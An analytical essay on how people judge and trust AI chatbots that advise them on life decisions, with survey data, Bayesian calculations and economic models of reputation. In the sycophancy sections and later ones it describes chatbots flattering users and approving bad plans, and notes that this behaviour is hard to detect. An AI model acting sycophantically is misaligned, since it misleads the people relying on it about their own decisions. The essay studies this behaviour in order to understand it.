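# How people learn whether to trust an AI advisor from noisy, delayed outcomes

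## Trust, reliance and the quality of advice

People increasingly ask AI systems what to do with their lives, and they find out only later, and never with certainty, whether the advice was good. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her salaried job and open a café. If she does, the café will take most of a year to fit out and open, and a couple more before the takings settle. By then the rent, the street and her health may all have changed. If she stays in her job, she will never learn how the café would have done. Meanwhile, she will have gone back to the same chatbot many times, about the lease, her sister or a rash, and formed some view of how far to trust it. It is unclear what that view rests on, and whether anything in her experience would let her discover that she has a poor advisor.

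### How many people ask, and about what

Many people ask chatbots questions like hers. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. In about 6% of these, someone asked what they personally should do. Of those requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. An internal document from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts life advice at 15% of conversations, nearly half of it about relationships, according to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). OpenAI did not publish that figure. An employee passed the document to the New York Times, according to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). There is no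 published definition of "life advice", so the gap between 6% and 15% may be due as much to different ways of counting as to differences between users.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for personal advice or support vary with the wording of the question. The research firm Opinium polled 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, and 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, rising to 42% in Generation Z (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. An Elon University survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), found that 27% of adult internet users use AI for personal, social or emotional purposes.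 These purposes include amusing oneself, so the figure doesn't measure how many people seek advice. Of the 27%, 67% had consulted AI about health, fitness or lifestyle, 41% about major financial questions and 39% about career or education.

MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports the highest figure, with more than half of American and British adults having asked AI for financial advice. This is hard to reconcile with Gottfried and colleagues' finding that about half of American adults don't use chatbots.

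People may also describe their own AI use inaccurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared about 140,000 messages from chat histories donated by 52 regular users with the same people's accounts of their use. Only 12 correctly named the role in which they used AI most. Asking the AI to make a decision ranked first in the histories but fourth in the self-reports. The sample was small and included only people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so it does not represent the public, but the direction of the error suggests that surveys understate how often people ask AI to make decisions.

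### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an advisor's advice is good enough to act on. Reliance is acting on the advice. Either can occur without the other. The woman may trust the chatbot's case for the café but not rely on it, because the bank refuses her a loan and she stays where she is. People may also rely on advice they doubt when they have no alternative. Anthropic found users who told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and someone in that position may follow the advice without trusting it.

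*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance rather than trust. Participants were asked two to three weeks after a conversation whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, and about three quarters said they had. Questionnaires about trust can also be hard to interpret. In the Elon survey, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, while 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in its information and advice. It seems quite a few people think the advice is good without trusting it very much.

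Ideally, people's reliance on an advisor is calibrated, meaning they follow it more where its advice is better than their own judgment and less where it is not. Heavy reliance can therefore be appropriate. On yes-or-no questions of equal importance, someone who would be right five times in ten alone should follow an advisor who is right six times in ten, but someone who would be right nine times in ten should not defer to an advisor who is right eight times in ten. Both situations can arise in one conversation. The chatbot probably knows more than the woman does about lease clauses and typical margins on coffee, but she knows more about how she copes with a seven-day week.

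When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can measure overreliance by counting how often people follow wrong outputs. Cheng and colleagues point out that most research on AI reliance uses such tasks, and that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is less clear when the answer can't be checked. They instead examine how much of the judgment a person hands over to the AI. If the woman asks "should I open the café?", she is using the AI as what they call a decision-maker. If she asks for the possible ways of leaving a job and the downsides of each, the AI is a strategist and she still makes the choice. In the donated histories, which run from December 2022 to August 2026, the share of personal questions that used the AI as a decision-maker rose, while the share that used it as a strategist fell.

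That is good evidence of how much people defer to an advisor, but not of whether they are wrong to. Someone whose advisor has better judgment would do well to defer more. One can still object, as Cheng and colleagues do, that making up one's own mind is valuable in itself, but that objection is about autonomy and would apply even to an excellent advisor.

### Quality, results and feedback

Advice quality is how good the advice was given what could be known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Imagine a hundred women with the same savings, experience and empty shop, each deciding whether to open a café. Seventy would end up better off if they opened it and thirty worse off, by similar amounts. Advice to open the café is then good for all hundred, even though thirty of them will lose money by following it. To each of those thirty, who sees only her own result, it would look much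 like bad advice.

One way around this is to simulate the hundred lives. In a study described by MIT Sloan, the economist Taha Choukhmane and co-authors had 1,000 participants write questions for an AI financial advisor. They put the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people, turned the replies into saving and investment decisions, and simulated each life from age 22 to 90 with random shocks. The advice was generally sensible when measured against standard economic models, though weak on adjusting spending after an income shock and on rebalancing a portfolio. Because the study covered many simulated lives, one investor's luck could not sway the result. The method needs an agreed standard, which the café question lacks because much depends on how the woman weighs security against boredom.

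Advice can be good or bad even when the right choice depends on a person's values. If someone is deciding whether to open a café, her values determine which risks are worth taking, but advice that gets the rent arithmetic wrong, or leaves out the most likely way for a café to fail, is poor whatever her values are.

The advisor knows mostly what the user types. In Choukhmane's simulations, questions written by people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than questions from the highly literate, with income and asset returns held equal. If the woman forgets to mention that part of her savings is owed in tax, the chatbot's answer may be reasonable given what she wrote but still bad for her. So "what could be known" has to include what a competent advisor would have asked. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models, the kind of AI behind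 chatbots, rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in whatever is missing. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own staff criticised ChatGPT's relationship advice on similar grounds.

Feedback is information that reaches the user about whether advice was right. A result, such as the café's takings in its third year, is feedback only to the extent that it helps the owner judge the advice she was given. AI companies often use the word for information sent by users. The thumbs-up button under Claude's replies, for example, sends the user's reaction to Anthropic, and a user can press it long before she can know whether the reply was right.

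### Sycophancy and kindness

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. This definition follows *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team with the same first author. If the woman's plan is sound, telling her so is good advice rather than sycophancy. Anthropic gives the example of a sycophantic model agreeing that quitting your job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

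Kindness is easily confused with sycophancy. A reply can be kind without being sycophantic if it sympathises with the woman about her office, praises her work on the menu, and tells her that five months of savings is too little to open on. A flatly worded reply is still sycophantic if it approves a bad plan because she likes it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 804 people, who imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either took their side or did not, in either a warm or a neutral style. Whether the reply took their side affected how much they thought they were in the right, but the warmth of its style made no significant difference.

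Sycophancy about facts is fairly easy to detect because anyone can check them. Social sycophancy, the term researchers use for affirming a person's actions and self-image, is harder to detect because there is no outside fact to check it against. It can even take the form of disagreement. In the researchers' example, someone who fears having done wrong is told "You did what's right for you", which both contradicts and validates them.

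Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a café can't tell from the answer "go ahead" whether it reflects a sound assessment or a habit of agreeing. To find out, they would have to present the same facts as a user who leans towards staying in the job and see whether the answer changes, which few people would think to do.

### The argument in five steps

The worry about AI advisors can now take the form of an argument, with four premises and a conclusion:

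1. People revise their trust in an advisor by what they observe.
2. In life decisions, results are few and late, and mostly due to causes other than the advice.
3. What people observe at once is how the advice strikes them, chiefly whether it agrees with them.
4. Sycophantic advice does well on that impression and worse on results.
5. So people's trust will follow agreement more than it follows quality.

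Suppose the woman, already leaning towards the café, consults two chatbots. One encourages her and the other warns her off, and by bedtime she has an impression of both. She will see the result only of the course she takes, perhaps three years later, and a rent rise and a wet summer will have affected it too. In the meantime she will ask hundreds of smaller questions and form a small impression from each reply as soon as she reads it. Even if she is neither vain nor foolish, her trust can drift towards the encouraging chatbot because she learns from these immediate impressions.

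Each step of this argument is open to dispute. People may not revise their trust much from what they observe if they already have a settled opinion of computers or take their view from friends and newspapers. Results may be less scarce than the café example suggests, because large decisions break up into small ones. The woman can find out within a week whether the chatbot had the licence fee right. Agreement also may not dominate first impressions. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said that their AI at times agrees with them too much, so many users do notice.

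Sycophantic advice may not always lead to worse results, since a person who feels supported might work harder at the café. Sycophancy may also be too rare in some systems to matter much. Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged it in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships, and the company reports that its next model halved the relationship rate. The classifier was itself a Claude model, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

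The conclusion also depends on people taking agreement at face value. If the woman knows that her chatbot would have praised any plan, its praise carries no information and should not change her trust in it. The 35% who notice too much agreement have taken a step towards discounting it, but it is harder to work out how much of their confidence in an advisor came from its flattery.

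## How many outcomes it takes to tell a good advisor from a lucky one

The argument's second premise is that the results of life decisions are few, late and mostly due to causes other than the advice. Whether this stops people from learning depends on how many results they would need, which we can calculate with simple probability.

Suppose there are only two kinds of chatbot, good and poor. Decisions that follow a good one's advice end well 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a poor one. The woman with the café plan doesn't know which kind she has. Suppose also that she knows both percentages, that she can tell whether each decision ended well, and that the results are independent of each other. These assumptions make her task much easier than it really is.

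### Updating on each result

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If she thinks her chatbot is as likely to be good as poor, her odds are 1 to 1. Each new result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that result is if the advisor is good than if it is poor. For a decision that ends well, the ratio is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. For one that ends badly, it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. So after s successes and f failures:

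new odds = old odds × 1.2^s × 0.8^f

Dividing the odds by the odds plus one turns them back into a probability. Five successes in a row multiply her odds by 1.2^5, or about 2.5, which raises her probability from 50% to about 71%. A more typical run from a good advisor is three successes and two failures, which leaves her at 53%. She would need 17 successes in a row to pass 95%.

Failures are almost as weak as successes as evidence. If she had started out 90% confident, five bad results in a row would lower her confidence only to 75%. She would be following the rule correctly, though an onlooker might call her stubborn.

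Comparing two chatbots does not help much. Suppose someone makes five decisions on the advice of a good chatbot and five on the advice of a poor one. The good one will have more good outcomes about 50% of the time, the two will tie 24% of the time, and the poor one will have more 26% of the time. The poor chatbot therefore looks at least as good in half of these comparisons, and it takes about 140 decisions with each to reduce that to 5%. A poor chatbot can also get a perfect record by luck. The chance that all five decisions made on its advice end well is 1 in 32, so if a million people each made five decisions with it, about 31,000 of them would see only good outcomes.

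### Where the figure of 265 comes from

Suppose she wants at most a 5% chance of misjudging the chatbot, whichever kind she has. She will count the successes in n decisions and call the chatbot good if its success rate is above a cut-off between 50% and 60%.

With a poor advisor, the share of successes varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.50/√n. With a good one, it varies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.49/√n. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% lie as far below it. The gap of ten points therefore has to fit 1.645 standard deviations from each side:

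0.10 = 1.645 × (0.50 + 0.49)/√n

This gives n = (1.645 × 0.99/0.10)², or about 265. The cut-off is about 55%, or 146 successes. At two large decisions a year, she would need a little over 130 years to collect that many outcomes.

She can save time by updating her odds after every result and stopping once they reach 19 to 1 either way, which is 95% certainty, instead of fixing the number of results in advance. The natural log of her odds starts at zero, and she stops when it reaches plus or minus 2.94. Since she reaches the correct stopping point 95% of the time, the log moves an average of (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.94 = 2.65 in the right direction. Each result from a good advisor moves it by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020, so she needs an average of 2.65 / 0.020, or about 130 results, and nearly the same number for a poor advisor. Collecting 130 results still takes 65 years, and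 an unlucky run could take much longer.

A 5% error rate is a scientist's standard, and arguably stricter than anyone needs for choosing a chatbot. If she accepts a one-in-five chance of error either way, she needs only about 70 outcomes, but that is still more large decisions than she is likely to face.

A better objection is that advisors who are hard to tell apart can't differ very much, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. If their success rates differ by ten percentage points, following the worse one gives her one extra failure in every ten decisions, or two over 20 large decisions. How much those two failures matter depends on which decisions they affect, and the café could be one of them.

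### Large gaps and gross errors

Big differences in quality take far fewer results to detect. If good advice ends well 80% of the time and poor advice 50%, the same calculation gives (1.645 × 0.90/0.30)², or about 25 results. Each success multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4, so five successes in a row raise her confidence in the advisor from 50% to 91%. If she can stop early, she needs about 15 results on average.

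A single mistake can be strong evidence that an advisor is poor if good advisors rarely make it. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman to apply for a start-up grant that doesn't exist. If a good advisor makes an error that bad in 1% of conversations and a poor one in 20%, the likelihood ratio is 0.05, and one such error lowers her probability that the chatbot is good from 50% to below 5%. That is as much evidence as 13 failed decisions in a row. She also wouldn't have to wait long for it, because a poor advisor has an 89% chance of making at least one such error within ten conversations, compared with about 10% for a good one.

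The argument that people can't learn from experience has a limit, because a user can probably find out within weeks that a chatbot is hopeless. She can recognise gross errors without waiting to see how a decision turns out. She can't recognise every fault this way, so a mediocre advisor still looks much like a good one. For example, a sycophantic chatbot may be right about every grant and lease clause and still approve a plan that it should have questioned.

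A fixed bias can also show quickly, because an advisor's recommendations are themselves evidence. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an advisor who may be good or bad. A good advisor has imperfect information and the same aims as the person she advises, while a bad one is biased towards one decision whatever the facts.

In the café example, suppose that going ahead is right half the time, that a good advisor follows information that is correct 60% of the time, and that a biased advisor always recommends going ahead. A good advisor then recommends going ahead with probability 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. So a recommendation to go ahead multiplies the odds that the advisor is good by 0.6 if it proves right and by 0.4 if it proves wrong. A single recommendation against going ahead rules out the biased advisor. In Morris's model, recommending the course a biased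 advisor would favor always lowers an advisor's reputation, even when the advice turns out to be right.

The woman could apply this to her chatbot, but it would work less well because these numbers depend on a good advisor saying no half the time. People tend to ask about plans they have already thought over, so a good advisor might approve 90% of them. Five approvals in a row would then lower her confidence that the chatbot is a good advisor only from 50% to 37%.

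Morris also finds that the test can make the advice worse. A good advisor who knows that saying "no" makes her look unbiased has a reason to say it against her own judgment. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information.

### When the advice changes little

The figure of 265 assumes that the quality of the advice affects every result, but often it doesn't. The bank may refuse the loan whatever the chatbot said, or the woman may do what she had already decided to do. The effect of the advice is then mixed with other causes of the result, a problem statisticians call confounding.

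Suppose the advice changes what she does in only a third of her decisions. In the other two thirds, half her results are good whichever chatbot she has. Her overall success rate is then 53.3% with a good advisor (two thirds of 50% plus one third of 60%) and 50% with a poor one, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.3.

The random variation in her success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of results, so she needs about nine times as many, or roughly 2,400, to detect a gap a third as large.

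| Success rate, good against poor | A success multiplies the odds by | Belief after five successes, from 50% | Results needed for 5% error | Average if she can stop early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 50% | 1.6 | 91% | about 25 | about 15 |
| 60% against 50% | 1.2 | 71% | about 265 | about 130 |
| 53.3% against 50% | 1.07 | 58% | about 2,400 | about 1,200 |

She would need fewer decisions if she knew which ones the advice had changed, because she could ignore the rest. She would then need 265 changed decisions, or about 800 decisions in all. To identify them, she would have to write down what she planned to do each time before asking for advice.

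If a sycophantic chatbot approves whatever a user is already inclined to do, her results reflect only her own judgment, and the chatbot will seem exactly as good at deciding as she is. A better chatbot would change her results only in the cases where it talked her out of something.

Her results also share causes. A recession that empties the café will probably hurt her savings and her husband's job too, and if she had asked the chatbot about all three, she would count one piece of bad luck as three failures. Even if the correlation between every pair of results is only 0.1, she can't estimate the underlying success rate more precisely than she could from ten independent results, no matter how many results she collects.

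### When she doesn't know how often good advice fails

The example so far assumes the woman knows that good advice ends well 60% of the time, but nobody could give her that figure. How often good advice about a café ends well depends on the town, the year and what she counts as a good outcome. If 55% of her decisions end well, her advisor may be a good one answering hard questions or a poor one answering easy questions.

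*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) analyzes how this kind of uncertainty affects learning. It begins with the standard model, in which an observer knows how often each signal occurs under each hypothesis. In that model, the likelihood ratio favoring the true hypothesis grows without limit as signals accumulate, so the observer eventually becomes certain of the truth.

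They point out that this certainty depends on her attributing any mismatch between the data and her hypotheses to chance. Suppose the woman is sure that her advisor's rate is either 60% or 50%, and that 5,600 of 10,000 decisions end well. Bayes' rule then gives odds of more than a quadrillion to one that her advisor is good. Yet a 60% advisor would practically never score so low, since 5,600 is eight standard deviations below the expected 6,000, and a 50% rate fits the data even worse.

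Acemoglu and his co-authors instead let the observer be unsure of the rates themselves. With enough results she still learns the long-run success rate, r, and chance drops out of the picture. What she believes about the advisor then depends on how plausible she had thought that rate would be for each kind:

final odds = starting odds × (plausibility of r for a good advisor / plausibility of r for a poor one)

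In the standard model, each new result adds another ratio to the product. Here, a single ratio covers the whole record, and more results don't change that ratio once r has settled.

For example, suppose an observer thinks that good advice in her circumstances might end well anywhere from 45% to 75% of the time, and poor advice anywhere from 35% to 65%, with every rate in each range equally likely. If her success rate settles at 70%, she knows that the advisor is good, and if it settles at 40%, she knows that it is poor. But a rate between 45% and 65% is equally likely with a good or a poor advisor, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even after ten thousand decisions she believes what she believed at the start. If her advisor is good and her ranges are right, her success rate will settle in this overlap two times in three. In the paper's general model, the observer never excludes any rate under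 either hypothesis, so she can never be certain.

The main theorem is about disagreement between two people who see the same results. In the paper's example, each person expects the success rate to settle within a narrow band, the two bands don't overlap, and each person allows a tiny chance that the results carry no information. Any rate that emerges falls outside at least one person's band, and that person decides that the results are uninformative and keeps the original opinion. If two such people judge the same chatbot, one starting at one third and the other at two thirds, they will end up at least a third apart even if they share every result.

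This theorem is about agreement between people, so it has limited bearing on a single user. When the uncertainty about rates is very small, each person still expects to learn the truth, but the two may not end up agreeing. Their disagreement can survive if they give surprising rates a fairly generous probability, but it disappears if that probability falls as fast as it does in a bell curve. The two can also hold nearly the same view for a long period in the middle. The woman's difficulty is simpler and probably more serious, because her uncertainty about how often good advice fails isn't small to begin with.

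Too much success can also be a reason for doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who is considering someone for promotion and hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would impress her and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt that the journal is so selective. If every decision the woman made with her chatbot turned out well, she should likewise wonder whether the decisions were easy or whether she was counting almost anything as a success.

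If a user put the same kinds of question to two chatbots and tossed a coin each time to decide which to follow, she could learn which was better without knowing how often good advice fails. But she would still need about 140 decisions with each chatbot. That is more than any single user has, though a company with millions of users would have enough.

### Advisors who choose when to be honest

All of these calculations treat an advisor's quality as fixed, like the bias of a coin, but economists have also studied advisors who choose when to tell the truth. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who has to decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only conduct can show that the other person is reliable, so that person benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit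 from using that reputation to deceive. A friend would therefore build a long record of good advice, but so would an enemy who is waiting for the right moment to mislead.

In Sobel's model, the friend always tells the truth, so a proven lie exposes the enemy at once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) instead assumes that the advisor's own information is unreliable, so a failed forecast may be either a lie or an honest mistake. The advisors it considers are company insiders and financial gurus, whose announcements move prices. Opportunists among them can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

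Suppose an honest tipster has yes-or-no information that is right 60% of the time. A dishonest tipster with the same information who reverses half of his tips is right 50% of the time, and by the earlier arithmetic it takes about 265 tips to expose him. If he reverses only one tip in ten, he is right 58% of the time, and it takes about 6,500 tips.

Noise makes an unintended fault in a chatbot, such as a habit of giving in to the user on one question in ten, just as hard to detect as deliberate scheming.

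High trust can make deception even less risky for the advisor. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender that always wants the public to take the same action, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk of infection is high. The public thinks the agency may be a mostly honest type that raises occasional false alarms, so a false alarm doesn't prove bad faith. In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, if its reputation is very high, it raises the alarm every time and the public still believes it. Each false alarm lowers its reputation, but that reputation starts high enough for the agency to tolerate the loss.

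Still, noise doesn't protect a dishonest advisor forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that a long-lived player whose conduct others see only through noisy signals can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it has an incentive to abandon. Once people have nearly made up their minds, a single lapse does little damage to the player's reputation, so it keeps lapsing, and the many small lapses eventually reveal its behaviour. They note that Benabou and Laroque's manipulator also reveals himself eventually, at least in equilibria where his behaviour depends only on his current reputation.

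This is consistent with the public never fully finding him out, because belief can approach certainty without reaching it on any particular day. "Eventually" may also mean after thousands of tips. The proof assumes that observers can work out the player's conduct from how often each signal appears, which the woman can't do if she doesn't know how often good advice fails. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last in the long run only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about what kind of player has it, such as when the player changes from time to time.

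## Delayed results, unseen alternatives and advisors that change

The calculations so far assumed that the woman learned the result of every decision she made with the chatbot's help, early enough to use it. In practice, her record would have large gaps. Results arrive years after the advice, and she never sees how the option she turned down would have gone. The results she does see are a biased sample, and the company may have replaced the chatbot before the first important result arrives. Some of these problems would remain even if she lived long enough to make 265 decisions.

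### Which piece of advice was to blame

Suppose the café closes in its third year. By then the woman has asked the chatbot about the lease, the opening hours, the price of a flat white and whether to hire her sister. She knows that something went wrong, but not which advice to blame. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem: working out which of many earlier actions produced a late result. A program that learns chess by playing whole games has the same difficulty, because it gets the result only at the end.

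Suppose she followed 20 pieces of advice, each with a 5% chance of being bad enough to close the café, and nothing else could close it. The café would then have a 64% chance of closing. If it closed, the probability that any particular piece of advice was that bad would rise only from 5% to about 8%, and by less if a rent rise could also have closed the café. If she had seen a separate result for each piece of advice, she would know which ones were bad.

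Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* describes experiments in which people made decisions in a simulated market repeatedly, in excellent conditions for learning. Their average results improved but stayed poor compared with what was possible, especially when the market's feedback was complex, and experience did not reduce the harm from that complexity. Participants raised their scores by changing how much weight they gave to different cues, without coming to understand how the market worked.

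People in tasks like this often overlook actions that haven't taken effect yet. If the woman cuts her prices in March and sees no new customers in April, she may cut them again in May. By July the café is full and losing money on every cup. She could easily conclude that the chatbot was wrong to recommend lower prices, when the first cut would have been enough.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied delayed results in a game with AI advisors. They recruited 30 video game players and analysed the data from 26. Each player commanded one side in a naval battle, with five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, an advisor called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another called OffenseAI recommended how many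 to use for attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. A final score appeared at the end of each game. Each player played two practice games and then six more.

Neither advisor was always right, but DefenseAI's mistakes mattered more. It tended to recommend sending defenders at once and in a group, while the players who scored best sent them late and a few at a time. OffenseAI tended to recommend attacking early, but attack timing had less effect on the score. After a bad game, a player would have gained most by overruling DefenseAI. Many players instead left their defence unchanged and attacked later, against OffenseAI's advice. After good games, they were more likely to keep attacking early. The link between the last result and changes in attack timing was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

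Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong advisor. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study had only 26 participants, and the researchers inferred blame from changes in play. They asked players after every game how much they trusted each advisor, but did not analyse the answers. They suggest that players thought they had lost through weak defence, so they held aircraft back from the attack as a reserve. If so, some of those players had found the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. No group got immediate feedback, so the study can't show that the delay caused the mistake. The delay was also only a few minutes.

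Still, the woman might do something similar. If the café struggles because the chatbot underestimated the rent, she can't do much about the signed lease, so she may change the menu instead. She may then remember the menu as the mistake and stop trusting whoever suggested it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even if she could trace the closure to the advice to open, she wouldn't know that the advice had left her worse off, because her old employer might have made her redundant that year. To measure the effect of the advice, she would need to know the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had she chosen otherwise. She can never observe that. What happened to her former colleagues is a poor substitute, since people who stay in a job tend to differ from people who leave it.

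Random assignment can fill this gap for a large group. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website in 2013 for people struggling with a decision. They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and a virtual coin toss determined whether the site advised them to make the change. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. The 22,511 usable tosses included 2,186 about quitting a job and 893 about starting a business.

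Before the toss, people who got heads were on average no different from people who got tails. If the groups differed in happiness later, the coin was therefore the likely cause. Most people did as they would have done anyway, especially on questions that outside raters had judged important. On those, getting heads raised the share who had made the change after six months by only 11 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who had changed:

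effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Among people deciding important questions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months. Dividing by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate was 5.2 points for quitting a job and 2.7 for breaking up, both with wide intervals. Less important changes, such as dyeing one's hair, had no clear effect. These estimates apply only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them.

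A simple comparison of people who changed with people who didn't gives a gain in happiness of about 1.0 point on the important questions. That figure may be roughly right, given the margin of error, but the comparison alone couldn't show that the change made anyone happier. The people who changed were younger, less likely to be married and lower paid than those who didn't, and they probably also differed in ways that Levitt couldn't measure.

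Even this method can give weak evidence, as it did for starting a business, the question closest to the café. The estimated effect at six months was a gain of 5.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +16, which is wider than the whole scale. Although hundreds of people tossed a coin over this question, the result doesn't show whether starting a business made them happier. The study also stopped at six months, before the woman's café would have opened.

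Levitt also asked people at two months whether they had made the correct decision. Making an important change raised this rating by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the change's effect on happiness was still unclear. Across all questions, the correlation between happiness and feeling that one had decided correctly was only 0.18. If the woman asks herself a couple of months after resigning whether the chatbot was right, she will probably have an answer, but it will be a poor guide to how her life is going.

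The findings also complicate the worry about sycophancy. If people who can't decide tend to be too cautious, a chatbot that told all of them to go ahead might do some good on average without assessing anyone's plan. But one study of self-reported happiness is limited support for this. Levitt recruited mainly through media linked to his Freakonomics books and podcast, so his participants were mostly young, educated and favourably disposed to him. He received only 8,159 completed six-month surveys, partly because the study ended before some participants were due to get one.

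The woman could toss a coin too, but it wouldn't help her learn, because she would still see the result of only one choice and have nothing to compare it with.

### Seeing only the plans that went ahead

The results that users never see are often the most informative about an advisor. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their earlier work on how people stay confident in poor judgment. An employer who hires based on interviews learns how the people hired perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have done.

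Advice about plans has the same structure. Suppose two chatbots each review 100 plans, 80 of which would go well, and each advises against ten. The skilled chatbot picks its ten from the 20 bad plans, while the unskilled one picks at random. If everyone follows the advice, 89% of the plans the skilled chatbot approved go well, compared with 80% for the unskilled one, so each success multiplies the odds that a chatbot is the skilled one by only 1.1.

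The woman could find out which chatbot she had much faster if she knew how the rejected plans would have turned out. All ten plans that the skilled chatbot rejected would have failed, compared with only about two of the ten that the unskilled one rejected. If she learned that two rejected plans would have failed, her confidence that she had the skilled chatbot would rise from 50% to about 96%. But nobody carries out the rejected plans, so nobody finds out. Users of the unskilled chatbot see four plans in five succeed and have little reason to complain. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this situation and found that people can learn to place too much confidence in poor judgment, and keep doing so, under a wide range of conditions.

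Advice can also help bring about the result that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he takes this as proof of his insight. Likewise, if a chatbot's enthusiasm made the woman work harder at the café, the chatbot would look like a good judge of business plans even though it was its encouragement that had helped. This mistake might not matter to her until she asked it to choose between two plans.

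The waiter could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't. But if his judgment is sound, the test will cost him money. The woman has the same problem on a larger scale, because she can only find out whether her chatbot is right to say no by doing some of the things it advises against. That may be worth trying for a small decision like a sandwich menu, but few people would sign a five-year lease just to test the advice.

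Robin Hogarth later called situations like these wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Kind environments provide plentiful, accurate feedback that connects results to the judgments that led to them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He made his predictions after feeling patients' tongues with his hands, and they always came true because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next.

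Hogarth and his co-authors make the distinction more precise by comparing the setting where people learn with the one where they apply what they learned. If the two differ only by chance, the environment is kind, however noisy it is. If they differ systematically, the environment is wicked, and a larger sample may not help. By this definition, the woman who needed 265 results was learning slowly in a kind environment, whereas the environment is wicked for a woman who never finds out how the plans her chatbot talked her out of would have turned out.

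Other people's experience doesn't necessarily help, because failures tend to disappear from view. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people may therefore overestimate how often new ventures succeed. If the woman asks every café owner in town how they got started, she will speak only to those whose cafés are still open.

Simulation is one remedy. In Hogarth and Soyer's earlier experiments, people watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The woman might likewise learn more from a thousand simulated cafés than from one real one, provided the simulation used realistic failure rates. She might well ask the chatbot for those rates, and the simulation would then depend on the advisor she was trying to judge.

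### Dropping an advisor too soon

Users also choose which advisors to keep consulting, which affects what they can learn. People return to what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They may discover that they have overrated something because they keep using it, but when they underrate something, they stop using it and the mistake stays uncorrected. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect.

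This could happen often with advisors. Of every 100 people who use a good chatbot with a 60% success rate, about 16 will get bad results from their first two decisions. If those 16 stop using it, they'll go on believing it was poor, because they won't see any later results that could change their minds.

The effect also occurs when people use a disappointing option less without abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the payoffs. These estimates average −0.14 rather than zero, and about 59% of them are negative.

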